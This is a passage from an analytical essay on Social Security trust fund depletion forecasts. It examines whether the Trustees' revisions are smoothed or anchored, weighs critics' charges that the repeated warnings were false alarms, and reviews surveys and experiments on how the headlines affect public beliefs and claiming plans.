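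In the worst case, where all the revisions in a report move together, each decade would have about ten independent observations and the margin of error on b would be roughly ±0.6. The coefficients of 0.68 and 0.81 would still differ significantly from zero, but 0.30 would not. So the evidence of smoothing is fair for the 1990s and 2000s, and the evidence for the 2010s is weak either way. Lahiri and colleagues conclude that the projections since 2010 are "close to being efficient". The results for targets up to 20 years ahead support this for the cost rate and the yearly balance, but b is still 0.26 for the trust fund ratio.

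Changes of method cause a different problem. The Congressional Research Service names four sources of revisions: routine data updates, model improvements, new laws, and outside events such as recessions. Of these, the actuaries can anticipate only the model improvements, because they make them. If they replace a method in stages over several reports, the revisions may run in the same direction even though the actuaries adopted each stage as soon as it was ready. This would appear as smoothing in the regression.

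The projections leave out a bill until it passes, so a revision can be easy to foresee even when the projections follow their rules. This happened with the 2025 tax law, which passed weeks after that year's report.

### The depletion date, report by report

Lahiri and colleagues did not test the depletion date itself. It is a kind of fixed event, since each report estimates the same moment, and the 23 revisions after the 2003 report are easy to list:

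| Reports | Change in the combined date, in years | Earlier | Later | Net change | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2012 | 0, −1, −1, +1, 0, −4, 0, −1, −3 | 5 | 1 | −9 | −0.24 |
| 2013–2026 | 0, 0, +1, 0, 0, 0, +1, 0, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, 0 | 3 | 4 | +1 | −0.59 |

Nearly every change up to 2012 was downward, yet b is slightly negative. The constant, a, absorbs the average revision of one year earlier per report, so b measures only whether an unusually large change tends to follow another. Here it didn't. The projected date moved four years earlier in 2009, for example, and did not change the following year.

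The run of downward changes is only weak evidence that the revisions were predictable. If each change were equally likely to go either way, at least five of the six would be downward about 11 percent of the time. Starting in 2003 also makes downward changes more likely, because that report had the latest date of any since 1991, which left more room to fall than to rise. There was a clearer pattern from 1998 to 2003, when the date moved later in six reports in a row. For the revisions from 1986 to 2003, b is 0.27, which suggests smoothing but could be due to chance.

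After 2012 the changes are small and tend to reverse. From 2021 to 2025 the date alternated each year between 2034 and 2035. Rounding is a simpler explanation for at least part of the b of −0.59 than the Trustees overreacting to news.

The headline date is a whole year, and the reserves either last past December 31 or they don't. Here is how five invented estimates would appear:

| Report | Estimated depletion | Published year | Actual move | Published move |
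|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | February 2035 | 2035 | – | – |
| B | November 2034 | 2034 | 3 months earlier | 1 year earlier |
| C | January 2035 | 2035 | 2 months later | 1 year later |
| D | December 2034 | 2034 | 1 month earlier | 1 year earlier |
| E | January 2034 | 2034 | 11 months earlier | none |

In the published years, the smallest moves appear as full-year changes and the largest does not appear at all. If an estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere in the year, a three-month move changes the published year a quarter of the time, and a nine-month move three-quarters of the time. OASI's published year stayed the same in 2025 even though the estimate moved by nine months, as the Social Security Administration noted in its summary.

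Rounding alone can also produce a negative b. Suppose the true estimate were New Year's Day 2035 and small random errors put each report's date in either 2034 or 2035. After a move to 2035, the next report could only stay there or go back. The expected b would be −0.5, because each error enters two successive revisions with opposite signs. The actual b, −0.59, is close to that.

Still, at least two of the changes since 2021 were substantial, though rounding made each look like a full year. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2023 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2023), the Trustees cut the reserves projected for 2032 from 57 to 43 percent of a year's benefits. The main cause was inflation, which led to a cost-of-living increase of 8.7 percent when the Trustees had projected 3.8. The yearly shortfall at depletion is about a fifth of cost, so losing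 14 percent of a year's benefits moves the date by around eight months. The change in 2025 was about nine months.

Comparing the reserves projected for a fixed day avoids the rounding of depletion dates. The last three reports projected combined reserves of $551 billion, $214 billion and $183 billion at the start of 2034, so the revisions were −$337 billion and −$31 billion. If the coefficient of 0.8 from the 2000s still applied, the 2025 revision would have been followed by a further cut of about $270 billion in 2026, enough to exhaust the combined funds before the end of 2033. The actual cut was about a tenth of that. One pair of revisions can't establish much, but it shows no sign of heavy smoothing.

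### Four ways a forecast can stay still

A depletion date might hold steady because little happened, because good and bad news canceled, because the forecasters let news in slowly, or because they started from last year's answer and adjusted the inputs to stay near it. All four can produce the same row of 2034s, so telling them apart requires looking at the changes behind the date:

| Explanation | What the changes would look like |
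|---|---|
| Little news | Small changes of every kind |
| Offsetting news | Large changes that happen to cancel, in no regular pattern |
| Smoothing | The same assumption moving the same way in report after report |
| Anchoring on last year's figure | Changes the actuaries choose moving against changes they can't control |

Of the possible explanations for the depletion date's stability, a lack of news is the easiest to rule out. In their 2026 report, the Social Security Trustees break down the change in OASI's projected trust fund ratio for the start of 2035, excluding the effect of the new projection period. Legislation lowered the ratio by 7 points, demographic changes by 8, and program data and methods by 1 each, while economic changes raised it by 12. These changes total 29 points, ignoring direction, but the net loss was 6. The changes don't offset each other this much every year. In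 the same breakdown in the 2025 report, they total 17 points and the net loss is 16.

Even these figures understate how much cancels, because each category is itself a net amount. In 2025, demographic changes lowered the 75-year balance by only 0.02 points. According to the Social Security Administration, the slower recovery in births lowered it by 0.11 and recent birth data by 0.02, while higher near-term immigration raised it by 0.05 and other new data by another 0.05.

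Smoothing is visible in particular assumptions. The Trustees lowered the assumed rate of disability awards in small steps, well behind the actual rate, and they have been lowering the assumed birth rate in the same way. The disability revisions improved the outlook, while the birth rate revisions worsened it. Slow revisions in opposite directions can add up to a total that looks efficient, as seems to have happened with the 75-year balance. Running the regression on changes in the balance from 2003 to 2026, excluding the effect of the valuation period, gives a b of almost exactly zero.

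Anchoring is the hardest to test, but new laws allow a rough check because the actuaries don't choose them. If the actuaries aimed for a steady result, their other changes should tend to offset the effect of new laws on the balance. The table includes every report since 2003 in which legislation and regulations changed the balance by at least 0.10 points. Figures through 2025 come from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, and the 2026 row is derived from the yearly totals given earlier.

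| Report | Legislation and regulations | All other changes except the valuation period |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | +0.14 | 0.00 |
| 2013 | −0.15 | +0.16 |
| 2020 | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| 2025 | −0.16 | −0.11 |
| 2026 | −0.16 | −0.37 |

Only 2013 fits the suspicion that the actuaries adjusted their assumptions to keep the forecast steady. In the last three cases, Congress had worsened the outlook and the actuaries' own changes worsened it further, which would be unlikely if they were trying to keep it steady. However, this check could miss an effort to hold the depletion date in place while letting the 75-year balance move. The 2026 report is consistent with that possibility, since faster assumed earnings growth kept the combined date in the same quarter while the balance had its largest drop since 1994. That is why Munnell's doubts about the earnings assumption matter here.

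The actuaries can't anchor on the date indefinitely, because they count the actual reserves every year. If they had been keeping bad news out of the near-term projections, the funds would keep ending the year with less than projected, and the date would eventually have to jump. The Congressional Research Service reports that the funds ended 2025 with slightly more than projected.

The published reports seldom show when the evidence behind a revision became available. An assumption changed in 2026 could reflect evidence from 2025 or evidence available since 2020. If the actuaries published a dated record of the changes they considered each year, including those they postponed, outsiders could check whether the postponed changes tended to be those that would have moved the depletion date.

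## Whether repeated warnings were false alarms

The Trustees have projected a depletion date in every report since 1985, and the program has paid its benefits on schedule throughout. Some economists and columnists conclude from this that the warnings are false alarms, and a few suspect that the people who repeat them want to cut the program.

### The charge

The argument took shape in the late 1990s, when some economists and politicians cited the projected shortfall as one reason to move part of the payroll tax into private accounts. President Clinton, who wanted Congress to act while the economy was strong, spoke of a chance to "fix the roof while the sun is still shining". Baker and Weisbrot (1999), in *Social Security: The Phony Crisis*, answered that the shortfall was more than 30 years away, would be small, and might never come, and that most of the people offering to fix the roof really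 wanted to "knock holes in it".

Their economic point was about the Trustees' growth assumption. The Trustees, who then projected depletion in 2034, assumed that the economy would grow by less than 1.7 percent a year, about half the rate of the previous three decades. Papadimitriou and Wray (1999), of the Jerome Levy Economics Institute, also thought the Trustees' assumptions were far too pessimistic.

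By the time President George W. Bush campaigned for personal accounts in 2005, the date had moved to 2042, which made the critics' case easier to argue. Weisbrot and Baker (2005), in *What Crisis?*, noted that the Congressional Budget Office expected the money to last even longer, until 2052. The economist Paul Krugman (2005), in *Stopping the Bum's Rush*, gave the same two dates and added "quite possibly forever". During the same debate, The Nation's editorial *Crying Wolf* said that on the optimistic projections, the danger of doing nothing was "nothing".

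The movement of the projected depletion date seemed to confirm that the warnings were false alarms. Angry Bear's blog post *Soc Sec XXX* listed the dates from the 1996 to 2000 reports, which moved from 2029 to 2037. Anyone who extended that trend would have concluded that the fund would never run out.

More recent critics can't say that the date is far away, so they make other arguments. The legal scholar Neil Buchanan wrote on the commentary site Verdict (2021) that a date that moves up and down by a year carries little information. He pointed to the low-cost scenario in that year's report, in which the reserves lasted until 2061 and the program had enough income by the end of 2092 to resume full benefits and make up the missed amounts. He also objected to the word "insolvent", because readers take it to mean "bankrupt" when the Trustees mean that the program could pay 76 percent of benefits.

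Margenau, who made his career at the Social Security Administration, recalls in *Little Green Spacemen and Social Security* (2025) that a man in his audience told him in 1973 that the program would go "belly up" before either of them collected a dime. A mentor had heard the same thing in the 1930s. Margenau thinks today's doubters are wrong too, because no politician will tell elderly constituents that their checks are shrinking by a fifth. The advocacy group Social Security Works is just as confident in its *Statement on the 2025 Social Security Trustees Report* (2025), writing, "There is no question Congress will act".

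### How those arguments have aged

The argument based on the moving date has held up worst. In 2010 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that depletion had come ten years closer in the five years since Krugman's column, because the projected date had also moved from 2042 to 2037. The date is now 2034, the same as when Baker and Weisbrot wrote, but depletion was more than 30 years away then and is now eight years away.

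Buchanan wrote that the depletion date was 2033 in both the 2014 and 2021 reports, but the 2014 figure was for the combined funds and the 2021 figure was for OASI alone. The error doesn't matter much, because a like-for-like comparison also shows a change of only one year, and he is right that a year means little. But a date that moves so little is barely receding, which is a reason to take the projection more seriously.

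The optimistic scenario has also been a poor forecast. By 2025 the trust fund ratio was slightly below even the high-cost path of the 2003 report. The Nation had mislabeled the dates, calling 2042 "the pessimistic scenario" when it was the Trustees' middle estimate. The low-cost depletion date for the combined funds has moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2021 report to 2051 in 2025 and 2048 in 2026, while the middle estimate is 2034 in all three.

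In Dorf on Law's *A Quick-ish Update on Social Security in the Post-Rational World*, Buchanan says the law requires the yearly reports to be pessimistic. But the Social Security Trustees describe their intermediate assumptions as best estimates, and since 2000 their errors have mostly made the program look healthier than it was.

The critics have a stronger case against the language of the warnings. The Washington Examiner's *Social Security insolvency is here* (2026) says "bankruptcy is upon us now", although the Trustees expect OASI to keep paying 78 percent of benefits. Krugman objected to such language in *Inventing a Crisis*, but granted that the warnings held a grain of truth because the payroll tax increase of the 1980s had been slightly too small. A Dartmouth blog post, *Krugman and Some "Other" Social Security Reform* (2008), defends the word "crisis" as an attempt to focus attention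 on how the budget changes when a society has many more retirees for each worker.

Weisbrot and Baker went further, saying that even the reduced benefits would be worth more than those of 2005 after inflation. This is plausible because new retirees' benefits follow wages. If scheduled benefits rise by 40 percent in real terms and the program can pay 75 percent of them, retirees receive 105 percent of the 2005 amount (1.40 × 0.75).

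This does not help people who are already retired when the money runs out, because their benefits rise only with prices and nothing offsets the cut. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimates that a cut of this kind would cost a typical couple retiring in 2033 about $18,400 a year. The National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare dislikes the alarmist headlines as much as Buchanan does, but it calls the 2026 report a "clarion call" for Congress to act now.

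The claim that Congress will act is a different sort of objection, because it accepts the forecast. Margenau expects a rescue before the reserves run out, which assumes that they would run out without one. There is precedent for such a rescue, though he recalls the program being about five years from trouble in the early 1980s, when OASI was in fact already relying on loans.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Brookings' *Moving backwards on Social Security reform* (2026) observes that Congress and recent presidents have moved away from reform as depletion has approached, and the two laws of 2025 that affected the program's finances both widened the deficit. Buchanan still thinks the finances are manageable, but he has become less confident. Writing after the second Trump administration began firing thousands of the agency's employees, he said he feared that people would give up on the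 program before Congress has to save it.

Congress seems likely to prevent most or all of a sudden 22 percent benefit cut, but this gives little indication of when it will act or who will pay.

### What waiting costs

The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget compares the changes needed to keep the combined funds solvent for 75 years if Congress acts now and if it waits until the reserves are gone:

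| Way to restore solvency | Act in 2026 | Wait until 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the payroll tax | by 4.25 points (34%) | by 4.9 points (40%) |
| Cut everyone's benefits | by 25% | by 29% |
| Cut benefits for new beneficiaries only | by 30% | not enough even at 100% |

The first two rows make delay look less alarming than it is usually described. Waiting eight years adds 0.65 points to the tax increase, or about 0.08 points a year. The Trustees' revisions between the 2025 and 2026 reports alone added 0.60 points. If only the size of the eventual tax increase mattered, there would be a fair case for waiting to see whether the forecast holds up.

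The combined funds would be short by about $412 billion in 2034, and people who start collecting that year would receive only a small part of all benefits. Congress can still protect everyone who already receives benefits if it acts now, but by 2034 it could do that only with new revenue.

Acting earlier also spreads the burden over more people, which is why the Trustees recommend it. The Roosevelt Institute's *"Will Social Security Run Out?" Is the Wrong Question* (2026), which denies that there is a crisis, concedes that Congress could have fixed the program at any time in the past two decades at "considerably less cost". The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget notes that removing the ceiling on taxable earnings would once have closed the whole gap but would now close about half of it.

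Delay is only part of the reason the shortfall has grown, since the Trustees have also lowered their assumptions about births and other factors. In 2005, Weisbrot and Baker called the shortfall smaller than those Congress had closed in each decade from the 1950s to the 1980s. By the Trustees' figures, it was then about 1.9 percent of payroll, roughly equal to the one closed in 1983. It is now 4.42 percent, more than twice as large, which undercuts their point.

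Buchanan argues that young people should want Congress to wait. An early fix would probably cut their future benefits, perhaps needlessly if the forecast is wrong. If Congress waits until checks are about to shrink, he expects it to find the money elsewhere, because cutting retirees' income by a fifth or more at once would badly damage the economy.

Buchanan may be right that a late rescue would favor higher revenue. But the one late rescue on record, in 1983, did not spare the young. The full increase in the retirement age fell on people who were then in their early twenties at most, while most retirees gave up only six months of a cost-of-living increase. His argument also depends on a fair chance that the reserves will last, which was easier to believe in 2005 than it is now, when they run out by 2039 in nearly all of the Trustees' simulations.

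### How to score a warning that invites its own failure

The people who issue this warning hope it won't come true. A mechanic who says the brakes will fail within a year unless the owner replaces the pads is not wrong if the owner replaces them and the brakes keep working. Similarly, the Trustees' projection assumes current law, so changing that law leaves the projection untested.

This could become an excuse for never being wrong, so it helps to say in advance what would count against the projection:

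| What happens | Verdict on the 2034 projection |
|---|---|
| The law stays the same and reserves run out between 2032 and 2039 | About right, given the published range |
| The law stays the same and reserves last beyond 2039 | False alarm |
| Reserves run out before 2032 | Too hopeful |
| Congress changes the law first | Check the reserves up to that point, then estimate what they would have been without the new law |

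We can start checking the projection before the 2030s. The Trustees expect the combined funds to hold $1.835 trillion at the end of 2028. If the difference from the projection were the same every year and we ignore interest, the funds would have to do better than projected by about $170 billion a year to last until the start of 2039, which would leave about $2.35 trillion at the end of 2028. To run out at the end of 2032, they would have to do worse by about $80 billion a year, which would leave about $1.6 trillion. A balance outside those limits, with no new law to explain it, would be good evidence against the projection.

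The last case in the table is harder to check, but it can be done, as with the disability fund, by adjusting the fund's record for the 2015 transfer. The adjusted record shows that the warnings of depletion in 2016 were sound. The later depletion dates projected for that fund, and the 2026 date projected for the hospital fund, were false alarms.

None of the projected depletion dates for the combined funds has arrived yet. The earliest, 2029, comes from three reports in the 1990s and will almost certainly prove too early, since the Trustees now expect the funds to hold about $1.5 trillion at the end of that year. New laws don't explain the error, because on balance the laws passed since 1997 have made the long-range outlook worse. If the funds last until 2034, those forecasts, made 32 to 35 years ahead, will have been off by five years, which is a real error but hardly a reason to have ignored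 them.

All 15 reports since 2012 have warned of depletion between 2033 and 2035. They all concern the same event, whose projected date has not yet arrived, so they amount to one repeated warning rather than 15 false alarms.

### What people believe

If the public had learned to ignore the warnings, few people would expect to lose their benefits. Surveys find the reverse. In 1998 a poll by Peter Hart Research, which Baker and Weisbrot quote, found that 60 percent of nonretired Americans expected much lower benefits or none. Gallup (2023) has asked nonretirees since 1989 whether the system will be able to pay them a benefit. The table sets some of the answers beside the latest combined depletion date at the time:

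| Survey | Expect no benefit | Projected depletion |
|---|---|---|
| December 1989 | 47% | 2046 |
| January 1994 | 52% | 2036 |
| August 2000 | 42% | 2037 |
| January 2005 | 50% | 2042 |
| July 2010 | 60% | 2037 |
| July–August 2015 | 51% | 2034 |
| June–July 2023 | 47% | 2034 |

The answers have little to do with the projected depletion date. As many people expected no benefits in 1989, when depletion was 57 years away, as in 2023, when it was 11 years away. Pessimism was higher in 2005 than in 2000 even though the date had moved five years later, perhaps because the campaign for personal accounts was starting. Pessimism peaked in 2010, in the aftermath of the recession.

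No Trustees scenario projects benefits close to zero. Even in 2100, under the intermediate assumptions, the program could pay 65 percent of scheduled benefits. Yet *Boomers are collecting Social Security* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a 2025 Harris poll in which 34 percent of millennials and 26 percent of Generation X agreed that they "will not get a dime" of the benefits they have earned, compared with 9 percent of people aged 61 and older.

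Some of this is probably a way of expressing distrust, since people answer differently when the question is about their own plans. Gallup (2026) asks nonretirees how much they expect to rely on Social Security. In 2023, 47 percent told Gallup that the system would not be able to pay them, but only 17 percent said it would not be a source of income. That second share was 19 percent in April 2026, with a margin of error of five points. In a Cato Institute survey of 2,000 people in late 2025, 30 percent said the program would not exist when they retired, but 82 percent of workers expected it to fund at least part of their retirement. Unless workers differ a lot from everyone else, some people gave both answers.

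So it is hard to know how many Americans really plan on getting nothing. Surveys also disagree on how many have heard the forecast. Randall (2026) reports on a new survey under the headline *Most Americans oblivious to Social Security's projected demise*, while an earlier online survey found that 91 percent knew about the projected depletion. The surveys may have asked about different things, such as the year rather than the general idea.

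### What a headline does to plans

A worker who believes the warnings might save more, which would help in old age, but might also claim benefits sooner to collect before a cut. Claiming at 62 instead of 67 lowers the monthly benefit by 30 percent for life.

Quinby and Wettstein (2021), in *Does Media Coverage of the Social Security Trust Fund Affect Claiming, Saving*, tested this in June 2021 by showing a short news article to 3,118 working-age adults from a nationally representative panel. Every version said that reserves would run out in 2034 and that revenue would then cover about three-quarters of benefits. Only the headline and the first sentence, which repeated it, differed. The control group read that the program faced a "long-term financing shortfall", and its members planned to claim at about 66 on average.

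| Headline | Planned claiming age, compared with the control group | Share expecting 61–80% of scheduled benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves will run out in 2034 | 0.5 years earlier (could be chance) | +3 points (could be chance) |
| Fund is headed toward insolvency in 2034 | 1.1 years earlier | no change |
| Revenue will cover only 75 percent after 2034 | 0.7 years earlier | +7 points |

The differences among the three depletion headlines in the first column are too small to rank them. The second column shows that stating the payable share gave people a more accurate idea of what they would receive, though they still planned to claim early. None of the headlines changed how much people planned to save, and only 7 or 8 percent of each group intended to save more.

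For someone whose full retirement age is 67, claiming at 65 instead of 66 lowers the monthly benefit by about 7 percent. Claiming early protects them from a benefit cut only if Congress exempts people who have already claimed. If Congress does nothing, the cut will apply to everyone, including early claimers, whose benefits are already smaller.

These are plans people stated minutes after reading one article. The whole effect came from people aged 25 to 54, who planned to claim 1.1 years earlier, while people aged 55 to 61 showed no effect. Most of those who reacted have years or decades to change their minds. But the older group in 2021 expected to reach full retirement age before the money ran out. Someone who is 62 today will be about 68 when OASI's reserves are due to run out, so the headlines may matter more to people near retirement now.

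Munnell (2025), in *Scary Headlines Drive People to Claim Social Security Earlier*, believes that fear is already leading people to claim early. Retirement claims were on course to rise 15 percent in fiscal year 2025, five times the average increase of the previous 12 years. The Social Security Administration offered other reasons, including the number of baby boomers turning 65 and the new law that raised benefits for some public employees. Munnell cites the headline experiment as evidence for fear, but it is weak support because the people old enough to claim in 2025 are close to the age group that didn't react. Munnell also blames that year's staff cuts and talk of fraud at the agency, which have nothing to do with the depletion date. Fear probably played some part, but the data don't show how large.

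Uncertainty about future benefits makes people worse off even if they never change their plans. In *The Welfare Cost of Perceived Policy Uncertainty*, Luttmer and Samwick (2018) surveyed people about the benefits they expected and how much they would give up to be certain of them. On average, people would forgo 6 percent of their scheduled benefits, or about 10 percent of the benefits they expected, to remove the uncertainty about what Congress will do. For example, someone with a scheduled benefit of $2,000 a month who expects about $1,200, but thinks it could be much higher or lower, would accept a guaranteed $1,080.

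In the same survey that supplied the 91 percent figure above, half of the respondents expected 63 percent of their scheduled benefits or less, which is worse than the Trustees projected. Part of the loss therefore comes from exaggerated fear, which better headlines could reduce. The rest comes from real doubt about the law, which only Congress can remove.

### Whether research on false alarms applies

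The worry that people respond less to repeated warnings comes mostly from weather forecasting. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas with higher and lower false alarm rates. Where that rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people.

Other studies have found less evidence that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found that a county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether residents took shelter. Dow and Cutter (*Crying Wolf*, 1998) studied South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 prompted evacuation orders and then hit elsewhere. They found that earlier false alarms had little influence on residents' decisions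 to leave.

Even the strongest of these results is hard to apply to Social Security. People in tornado country receive many warnings and learn within the hour whether each was right, while people who read the Social Security projections get the same warning every year and can't learn whether it was accurate until the depletion date arrives. If Congress has been slow to respond, a simpler explanation than disbelief is that the date is far off, which is the explanation the Washington Examiner gives.

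People can also see afterward whether a tornado warning was right, because sheltering doesn't stop the tornado. But a law can stop the reserves from running out, and then the public sees only that the checks kept coming. Margenau counts the man who interrupted his 1973 speech among the doomsayers who were wrong. The man was wrong about the checks, but nine years after the speech, the retirement fund had to borrow to pay them.
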